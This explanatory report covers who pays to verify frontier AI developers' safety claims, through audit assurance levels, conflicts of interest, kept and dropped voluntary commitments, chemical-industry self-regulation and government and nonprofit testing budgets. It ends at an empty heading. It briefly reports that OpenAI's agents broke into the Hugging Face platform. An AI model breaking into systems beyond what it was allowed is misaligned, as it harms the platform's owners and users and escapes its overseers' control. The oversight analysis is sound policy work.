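# Paying for the verification of frontier AI developers' safety claims

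## What is being verified, and who pays whom

Frontier developers are companies whose AI models are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They publish policies on the tests they will run before releasing a model, and later publish reports of the results. Most of the evidence behind these documents stays inside the company, partly for good reasons, since some of it is trade secrets and some would help people misuse the model. Outsiders can trust the documents, or someone can pay to have them verified. Verification means that a person or organization compares what the developer has promised or asserted with evidence that the developer does not control alone.

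Checking a developer's safety claims takes specialists, computing power and time inside the company. Who should pay for these is a separate question, because the developer being checked usually has the most money and the best access.

### Promises, claims and tests

A developer may promise to test a model before release for knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon, and some months later say that it ran the test. The promise is a stated commitment, a public statement about future conduct. xAI, which makes the Grok models, has committed to running "broader pre-deployment suites, more third-party evaluations". Nobody can check a commitment on the day a company makes it. This one will be hard to check later too, because it includes no numbers and a single extra test would arguably satisfy it.

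A safety claim concerns something that is already true or false. In its safety overview for the model GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI claims to have put in place universal monitoring of the model's full working record, including its written reasoning, to help secure its internal use. Readers of the overview have only OpenAI's statement as evidence that it did so.

A developer that says "we tested the model for dangerous biology before release" is claiming that the test took place, that it took place before release, that the tested model was the one customers got, that the test would have revealed dangerous knowledge if the model had it, and that the reported result is accurate. A verifier needs different evidence for each claim.

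It helps to distinguish evaluation from verification. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. An outside biologist who asks the model hard virology questions learns how well it answers them, but not whether the developer ever ran such a test. Someone who reads the developer's dated test logs may be able to confirm that a test happened, but not that it was any good. An audit covers both evaluation and verification. The auditor has access to non-public information and verifies claims and practices against a stated standard, such as a law or the company's own policy.

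*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) is the fullest proposal for such audits. It observes that outside bodies have so far mostly taken measurements and seldom confirmed specific claims, partly because companies have not made claims specific enough to confirm.

### Four ways to check the biology claim

The cheapest check is to read the developer's report. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, used 28 criteria to rate how developers reported their chemical and biological tests, applying only the relevant criteria to each test. They also noted the best rating that any test had earned on each criterion, so that developers could learn from published examples. The ratings cover only the reporting, so an excellent test can score poorly if the report gives too little detail.

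Some information about biology tests will also never be public. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts test information into what the public may have, what only trusted experts may have, and what should stay private. Reed and his co-authors allowed for this. Where a developer said it had withheld a detail for security reasons, they counted the criterion as met if a third party, which someone has to pay, attested to it.

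The next step up is to rerun the test or run a better one. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risk, did so for an OpenAI model released to a limited group on June 26, 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes four sets of knowledge questions, three sets of multi-step tasks such as designing proteins, and open-ended probing by staff with expertise in virology and molecular biology. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hazardous questions and supplied a variant of the model without its trained tendency to refuse. On a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, the model scored 68%, about nine percentage points above its predecessor.

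Verification costs money because the questions have to stay secret so that developers can't train on them, experts are scarce, and the developer has to prepare special versions of the model and support the people using them. Evaluators also have little time. SecureBio (2026) had access to the earlier GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9. For Astra, OpenAI agreed to five business days and SecureBio got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Under AEF-1, a set of minimum conditions that several evaluation organizations have adopted, 20 business days or more are often considered necessary.

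Even a good rerun leaves part of the claim unverified. SecureBio reported its main results for a version that was "stated to be the representative launch candidate", so it relied on that statement to know it had tested the right model. A test of a model's knowledge also doesn't show whether its safeguards work. When SecureBio tested the safeguards after the limited release, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best performers on the same test refused more than 90%. A customer could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a developer's truthful statement that it had tested such a model before release.

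The verifier has to see internal records to establish that the developer's own test happened as described. Dated logs would show when the test ran and on which version of the model. Training data would show whether the test questions were already in it, and a full list of test runs would show whether the company had reported only the favorable ones. In November 2026 OpenAI promised outside assessors roughly this kind of material. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, and training and evaluation data. Such records are among the most valuable things the company owns, so Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to work on monitored devices or on company premises, which adds security costs to the cost of expertise. Engineers also have to explain the records to the auditors.

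Interviews can uncover information that nobody wrote down. For example, a release checklist may show that the biology test was complete, while the person who ran it remembers a manager cutting its scope to meet a launch date. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees "tell you what you're missing". The value of interviews depends heavily on which employees the verifier may speak to. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's outside assessors, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance, although OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to others. Interviews take up the time of senior people on both sides, and one account is rarely enough, so the verifier has to conduct several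 interviews and compare them with the documents.

### A scale of assurance

Brundage and colleagues arrange these kinds of access into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels rank how much confidence an audit can support, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The table sets out the levels, using the biology claim as the test case.

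| Level | Typical length | What the auditor sees | What the audit could settle about the biology claim | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with filters on or off; some internal documents | Whether standard tests bring out dangerous knowledge | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of test and training logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Whether the developer ran its test as described, and on the model it released | About $1 million or more |
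| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, including their internal parameters; any relevant record or person | Whether a large undisclosed model escaped testing | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | As above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | The same, even against a developer set on deception | Several million dollars a year |

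The important difference between the second level and the third is the auditor's ability to catch deliberate fraud. At the two lower levels, the auditor assumes that the company is not actively hiding things, and so can catch mistakes and sloppiness but is unlikely to catch fraud. AAL-1 would therefore do little to reassure a skeptic who suspects that a developer would falsify its biology results. At AAL-3, the auditor may examine any system or decision and monitors the company continuously, though a very sophisticated deception could still succeed, for instance by compromising the monitoring itself.

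Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but guessed that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon. Four working days with a model seems too short even for AAL-1.

The prices deserve caution because Brundage and colleagues call them loose and very uncertain estimates, and several of these researchers work for organizations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research. Still, it is hard to dispute that costs rise with each level, since each adds people, time and access to the level below.

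### Five roles and where independence fails

Any check involves up to five roles. The payer supplies the money, the chooser picks the verifier, and the verifier does the work. The reader gets all or part of the result. An overseer, where one exists, inspects the verifiers and can bar bad ones. One party may hold several roles, and much of the argument over funding is about which combinations are acceptable.

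SecureBio's work shows how the roles can change. SecureBio asks the developer to pay for some assessments and takes no funding for others. It discloses which, and it never accepts money that depends on the result. The developer sees a draft and may point out confidential business information for redaction, but cannot remove unfavorable findings. The public can read the rest, except for details that would themselves be dangerous. There is practically no overseer, since AEF-1 is voluntary and SecureBio helped to write it.

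In Europe, SecureBio has a different payer, the European Commission. It belongs to a consortium that won a Commission tender for technical help with AI safety, under which it will spend three years supplying and developing biological tests. The Commission also chooses the verifier, but it may still need the developer's cooperation to see an unreleased model or an internal log.

Dependence on access can compromise even a verifier that takes no fee, because the developer can decline to invite it back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. According to NPR, METR also disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because it works with their unreleased models and uses their products without paying for all the computing power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher,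 told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

A verifier's other business with a developer may also create a conflict of interest. Accenture, the consulting firm that is Anthropic's first embedded assessor, also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to other companies under a separate commercial relationship. Accenture could lose that business if it displeases Anthropic, though this does not prove that it will be lenient. A developer with several verifiers to choose from can pick a lenient one, which is why Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms. They think banning fees that depend on results is not enough, because an auditor may still believe that its findings this year will affect whether it is hired next year. At AAL-3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. They discuss insurers, regulators and industry-wide levies as possible sources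 of money, but do not yet recommend any of them because there is too little evidence.

An honest verifier does the public little good if nobody outside may read the findings. Developers usually negotiate their contracts with evaluators in private, and these contracts can determine what an evaluator may publish. Some developers' reports do not name the evaluators. A body that oversees the verifiers would help, since it could read the full report even when the public cannot. American financial auditing has such a body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. Brundage and colleagues propose a counterpart for AI.

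All of this costs money. A careful developer pays for biologists, secure test environments and months of staff time, while a careless one can publish nearly the same claim for nothing. Buyers who cannot tell the two apart have no reason to pay the careful developer more, which distorts competition. Brundage and colleagues describe this as adverse selection, in which the cheaper, worse product wins because buyers cannot see the difference in quality.

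### From the 2023 commitments to the demands of late 2026

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that their models would undergo internal and external testing before release, including for biological risks. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish the thresholds at which they would judge a risk intolerable. Both sets of commitments were voluntary, and neither gave outsiders the right to inspect a company or the money to do it.

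Demands for outside checks grew in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture in mid-September. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, surveyed the competing plans that month in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Its companion piece, *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), warned that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people. On September 29, executives of six companies signed the White House Accord, a voluntary document with a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI named its four outside assessors on November 16.

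By late November OpenAI was also backing the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside frontier developers. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) listed who would license the auditors and who would pay them among the questions to watch at a Washington conference on December 1. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that two days later the White House announced that the Accord's signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. On that wording, the companies will choose and pay the auditors themselves.

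## How well unverified commitments have been kept

Companies' conduct after they made the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 gives some idea of what happens when nobody pays for verification. The evidence is limited because those who tried to measure compliance had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish.

### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that had signed the commitments by July 2024. The eight commitments were loosely worded, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company has outsiders "red-team" its models (attack them to find weaknesses). A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator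 describes. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator and agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six companies were the members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time. IBM scored 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50%, and Cohere 43%. Most of the others scored just under 40%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. Some of the gap probably reflects differences in the companies' businesses, since a firm that mostly uses other companies' models has little to report about protecting its own.

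The scores also varied widely by type of commitment.

| Commitment | What it covers | Average score | Companies scoring zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | Marking audio and images as AI-made | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting | Publishing capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 64% | 0 |
| Societal risk research | Safety research, privacy, protecting children | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | Exchanging warnings with companies and governments | 53% | 0 |
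| Red-teaming | Internal and external attacks on the model, across listed risks | 35% | 6 |
| Society's greatest challenges | Research on problems such as cancer, and public education | 35% | 5 |
| Third-party reporting | Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Model weight security | Protecting a model's internal parameters from theft | 17% or 23% | 11 or 10 |

The last row has two sets of figures because Wang and colleagues give Palantir, a data-analysis company, 0% in one place and 100% in another. The watermarking score is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models, and most of those still got full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

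All sixteen companies published what their models could do, which also helps market the models, but only five published safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every risk named in the commitment, including biological risk.

A zero means that the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point, which is weaker than finding that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish anything, and they have good reason to keep quiet about how they guard their model weights. Meta's 0% on weight security is therefore compatible with excellent security or none. But other companies earned points on weight security, so it seems possible to publish something without helping thieves.

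A point doesn't prove compliance either. Wang and colleagues relied on the companies' own statements and set a low bar where a commitment was vague. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, even though the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Salesforce claimed credit for paying outsiders who report security flaws, but it did not get the point because it never specified that the scheme covered its AI systems. The scores also cannot show whether a company did anything it would not have done without the commitment.

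### Publishing a policy and following it

The Seoul commitments were easier to check in one respect, because signatories had promised to publish a safety policy with their risk thresholds. They had also promised to hold back any model whose risk they could not keep below those thresholds. In March 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed eleven companies with a published policy, though xAI's was a draft.

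The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test a month earlier. It checked each company's actions against every component of the promise and found that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had fallen short on at least one. Meta and xAI are also on METR's list of companies with policies. Both results can be right, since a company can publish a policy that leaves out part of what it promised.

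More companies signed after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. By November 2025, eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had still not published a policy, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

Anyone can see whether a developer has published a safety policy, but not whether its staff measured a model honestly against the policy's thresholds, or whether its managers released a model that had crossed them.

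### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. A model that reached a given level of dangerous capability would need a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic originally wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not get the safeguards ready in time (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

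Anthropic did keep a demanding part of this policy. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include tighter security and filters that block questions and answers about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to develop better filters, and its current commitments still require ASL-3 protections.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic mainly argues that a company that pauses alone will fall behind less careful rivals and have less influence on safety. It also says that its thresholds proved hard to apply. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial left the question open. It adds that governments have been slow to act and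 that one company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed for more capable models. Version 3.0 therefore presents the most demanding measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company also changed its policy because the old one gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold. Admitting it would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. The same problem affects any policy under which the developer judges its own models, and it is a fairly direct argument for paying someone else to judge them.

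The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely saw the change as a broken promise, and that some had stopped believing any AI company's safety commitments. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression. One commenter replied that on more than a dozen occasions employees had said the company was bound to pause.

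Anthropic's written policy was weaker than an unconditional pledge to pause. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Partly for this reason, Williams and Freund thought a pause unlikely even before Anthropic dropped the pledge. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep, but they still think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks.

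Anthropic says it changed the policy before its models reached the higher capability levels. If so, it withdrew the promise before having to keep it, but outsiders mostly have to take the company's word that the models had not reached those levels. They would also struggle to check a new promise in version 3.0, under which Anthropic will try to match a competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they work better and cost about the same. Such evidence is hard to get while competitors' safeguards are also unverified.

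### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies have a much longer record of regulating themselves, and researchers can compare it with data on actual pollution. In 1989, five years after the Union Carbide accident in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the industry's main American trade association created the Responsible Care program. Every member had to adopt its code of more than 100 management practices. Companies set their own pollution targets and reported their own progress, much as AI developers now set their own risk thresholds. When King and Lenox studied the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

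They used the toxic emissions reports that American plants must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of production, and compared the prediction with its reported emissions. A company counted as improving if its plants became cleaner relative to similar plants.

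Companies were more likely to be members if they were dirtier, larger or better known. Members did not improve faster than non-members. They may have improved more slowly, but this difference appeared in only some of the statistical models and was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. The evidence that the program failed to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction without having done better than other companies.

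*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) reached a harsher conclusion, estimating from 1988 to 2001 data that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the program. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the same economists estimate that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year by one method and 0.66 by another.

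One possible explanation is that an accident harms the company that has it, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. By the same logic, AI companies should want to protect their model weights, which are valuable property. Yet weight security had the lowest score of any White House commitment, though this may reflect companies' secrecy about their security more than poor security.

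Responsible Care also seems to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the program began. Members could therefore benefit from membership whether or not they polluted less.

### When outsiders began to certify

From 2005, Responsible Care required its members to get third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) studied 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents. Neither result proves that certification did nothing, but together they give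 serious reason to doubt that having an outsider do the checking is enough to make it work.

The original code may be part of the reason. It called for a waste-reduction program, for example, but set no target. A certifier could confirm that the program existed even if the plant polluted as much as before. An AI audit that confirmed only that a developer has a testing procedure would have the same flaw.

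Evidence from other programs is somewhat more favorable to outside checks. Environmental Protection's *Study* (2008) describes a review of nine earlier studies, in which companies outside voluntary environmental programs performed 24% better than participants that monitored themselves. Participants with outside certification appeared to do less badly. King later concluded, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that successful programs often use third parties but also need pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation. *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024), which pools 103 studies of 23 programs, describes earlier findings as inconclusive, partly because most studies looked at only one program.

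The American nuclear industry's self-regulation included inspections and a credible threat of outside penalties. The industry's association twice gave its assessments of members to the federal regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by well-informed outsiders.

Researchers could judge Responsible Care only because the law made both members and non-members report their emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. The AI scorecards are not based on comparable data. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards and the Seoul signatories' published policies suggest that voluntary promises do change what some companies do. But when the evidence stays inside a company, outsiders usually cannot tell whether the company has kept its promise.

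## Who spends what on verification today

Governments, donors and investors are putting money into organizations that test frontier models, and the sums grew quickly in 2026. These sums are hard to add up because they measure different things. A government budget sets how much an office may spend in one year, a donor's pledge may cover several years, and an investor's money buys a share in a for-profit company. None of the figures in the table shows what an organization spent on checking developers' claims.

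| Organization | Sum | Date | Kind of money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, the US government's testing office | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Budget | All its work, including model tests and standards |
| CAISI | $10 million | Fiscal 2025–2026 | Loan | Evaluation tools and model tests |
| CAISI | $27 million | Fiscal 2027 | Budget request | All its work, with more testing |
| CAISI | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027–2032 | Authorization proposed in a bill | All its work |
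| UK AISI, the British government's testing office | A little under $90 million a year | 2026 | Budget (estimate) | Model tests and research |
| Alignment Project, which UK AISI runs | £27 million | February 2026 | Grant money from several funders | 60 research projects |
| METR | $13.6 million | 2024 | Donations received | All its work |
| METR | About $71 million | August 2026 | Pledges | All its work |
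| AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits | $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million | January 2026 | Money raised | All its work |
| AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum | More than $10 million | October 2023 | Pledges from developers and philanthropies | Research grants |
| Vals AI, a testing company | $40 million | August 2026 | Investment | Growth of the company |

### CAISI's budget and the plans to raise it

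The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, which ended in September, and in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The $10 million is an upper limit. Federal Budget IQ quotes the statement that accompanied the spending law, which reserves at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and allows "up to $10,000,000" for work through CAISI.

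CAISI also borrowed $10 million over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects. IFP, a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, therefore puts CAISI's operating money at about $15 million. Since February 2024 the fund has required agencies to repay at least half of any new investment, and since May 2025 it has prioritized full repayment, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026). If similar terms apply to CAISI, it will have to repay some of the loan out of later budgets.

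Only part of this money can go to checking American developers. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) lists five focus areas for CAISI: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing frontier models helps with several of these, but none is about verifying developers' claims.

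The Trump administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). About $11 million of the increase would pay for evaluating American and foreign AI systems. Another $5 million would go to "research and publishing of evaluations of frontier models" and to promoting AI that protects free speech and American values. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* proposes a program increase only for AI. It would cut the agency's total funding by more than half, mostly by ending one-time projects.

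H.R. 9363, Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law, would authorize a lower amount, $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. If it becomes law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

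Obernolte thinks his own bill's figure is too low. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needs. A month later he told a hearing that it would need "closer to $100 million a year", FedScoop reports. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the increase also faced a House rule that keeps such bills from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was $20 million at the time.

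According to its record, the House Science Committee adopted an amendment requiring CAISI to assess trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. Representative Zoe Lofgren withdrew an amendment on appropriations and the repayment of loans. CAISI could therefore be given more tasks before it gets the money to do them.

CAISI's budget for fiscal 2027 is still undecided. The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST and no separate figure for CAISI. House Appropriations Committee Democrats report $725 million for NIST's research programs, a cut of $119 million. Negotiations continue, and a temporary spending law runs out on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

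CAISI could also get money without a larger appropriation of its own. According to IFP, NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of the agency's main research account. They could move some of it to CAISI, though in a year of cuts the money would have to come from other programs. Other agencies could buy evaluations from CAISI or lend it staff, but IFP doesn't think such measures would be enough even for a small version of the office. IFP also supports a bill to create a NIST Foundation, a nonprofit through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellowships and joint projects. That would broaden CAISI's funding, but without strict rules, the foundation could end up taking donations from the developers that CAISI tests.

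### From an appropriation to a tested model

After the president signs a spending law, CAISI has to wait for the money before it can start hiring. According to a NIST outline of the process, NIST drafts a spending plan, the Commerce Department and the White House budget office review it, and Congress approves it before the funds reach NIST. A timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) listed the fiscal 2026 plan as under executive-branch review on June 16, 2026, more than eight months into the fiscal year. New AI models arrive much faster than this process moves. The administration prepared its $27 million request before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which IFP says brought a marked jump in the ability to carry out large cyberattacks.

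Most of the money goes to staff. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 per employee, the top step of the highest grade on the government's general pay scale in Washington. Benefits and other employment costs bring this to about $350,000. IFP adds 10% for overhead, and on top of that 10% for contractors and grants and 8% for computing power. The total is roughly $450,000 per employee, so $10 million would support about 22 people and $15 million about 33. The administration's request is similar, at $16 million for 34 new posts, or about $470,000 each.

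Computing power accounts for only about 7% of spending in this model, because much of the work is expert labor. An AI model's score can depend heavily on the tools and instructions it is given, so evaluators have to try several arrangements to find the best it can do. They also read through hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to check, for example, whether it failed because a test question was faulty. IFP expects CAISI to need more engineers at first to build the tests, and then to move many of them to running tests.

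Hiring such people is hard even with enough money. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that testing experts could easily earn more in the private sector. He wants CAISI to recruit them for limited "tours of duty". IFP thinks senior researchers and team leaders will need more than the general pay scale allows. NIST can offer them more under special hiring rules. H.R. 9363 also caps the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI may hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too. A larger budget therefore might not pay for as many testers as the cost per employee suggests.

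NIST expects its 34 additional AI posts to provide 25 full-time years of work in fiscal 2027, presumably because it cannot fill them all at the start of the year. Someone hired mid-year who then spends several months building a test may not produce a result until the following year.

### Britain and Europe

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million, which implies a little under $90 million for UK AISI. IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending as a share of the total government budget. This comparison indicates each government's priorities but is a poor guide to cost, because testing a given model takes about the same work whatever the size of the government paying for it.

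UK AISI also funds research that isn't verification. In February 2026 it announced 60 grants under its Alignment Project, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Several partners contribute to the project's £27 million, so that sum isn't the institute's own budget and shouldn't all be added to it. Such research may improve later tests, but it doesn't check whether any particular developer has kept its commitments.

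UK AISI, which has the larger budget, also seems to find more problems. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. The developers chose what to publish, and CAISI may have reported problems privately. Still, both offices depend on voluntary access to the models, so the contrast suggests that staff and money matter.

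The European Commission pays for some testing through contracts with outside organizations, such as its three-year agreement with SecureBio's consortium. The staff budget of the EU AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI models, therefore doesn't include everything the EU pays for expertise. Comparing countries by headcount can make Europe's testing capacity look smaller than it is.

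### Political control of CAISI

A government that pays for testing can also decide who runs it and who sees the results. In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic, where Burns had worked as a researcher. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft, and gave no reason.

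Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. No second outlet cited here confirms this, so it deserves some caution. Two people familiar with CAISI's role say the tests continue. If the report is right, taxpayers are still paying for them, but the public can't use the results to check what developers have said. Two months earlier, the administration had asked Congress for money partly to publish such evaluations.

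CAISI's results don't necessarily influence the government either. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models days before the Commerce Department blocked them with export controls. According to Transformer, the tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. No federal agency or developer is legally required to act on CAISI's findings.

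H.R. 9363 would offer some protection by writing CAISI's responsibilities into law, which would make it harder for an administration to let the office decline. It also calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some members of Congress have considered moving it out of the Commerce Department, because the department exists to promote economic growth and CAISI may find problems that delay a profitable product. But another department would have its own priorities, and the president could still fire its head. A legal duty to publish results, with exceptions for dangerous details, would more directly address what reportedly happened in June.

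UK AISI is also a government office without regulatory powers, but it appears to have more influence. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. These ties help its findings reach people who can act on them. They also place the institute close to the government of the day, so a future prime minister who wanted quieter testing could probably get it.

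### Donors, investors and fees

Private funding has recently grown faster than CAISI's budget. CNBC (2026) reports that in August 2026 METR, a nonprofit, announced about $71 million in commitments from donors over the previous six months. METR's tax filing for 2024 shows $13.6 million in contributions that year. The new commitments are more than twice what CAISI received in appropriations over three years.

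The $71 million consists of pledges that donors may pay out over several years, so it doesn't mean that METR now spends five times as much as it did in 2024. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. At the cost per employee that IFP assumes for CAISI, 50 people would use up the money in about three years, or sooner if METR hired more people or paid more to compete with the developers for staff.

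CNBC reports that METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, said it accepted none for investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Developers cover some of METR's computing costs, so the donations it receives understate the full cost of its work.

AVERI had raised $7.5 million of its $13 million goal when it launched in January 2026. It spends its money mainly on working out how audits should be done and persuading people to adopt them, so this shouldn't count as spending on checks of particular models. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund also funds research, including on better tests. Several developers and philanthropies contributed to it, making it an early example of companies pooling money for outside work. But a grant to study testing methods doesn't give the researcher the right to inspect a contributor's records.

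Investors have begun to fund evaluation companies. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds benchmarks of how well models perform tasks in particular industries, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Its possible customers include not only developers but also businesses that use models, such as a law firm that may pay for help choosing between two of them. These businesses mostly want to know how useful a model is, though, and may have little interest in whether a developer's safeguards against biological weapons work. Investors will probably first fund the kinds of testing that customers want to buy.

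Developers also pay some verifiers. Anthropic directly funds Accenture's work as an embedded assessor. It said it did this because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources". METR and other nonprofits plan to use their own money to try out parts of the same arrangement. OpenAI's contracts with its four assessors add to private spending.

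### Who funds the tests that developers report

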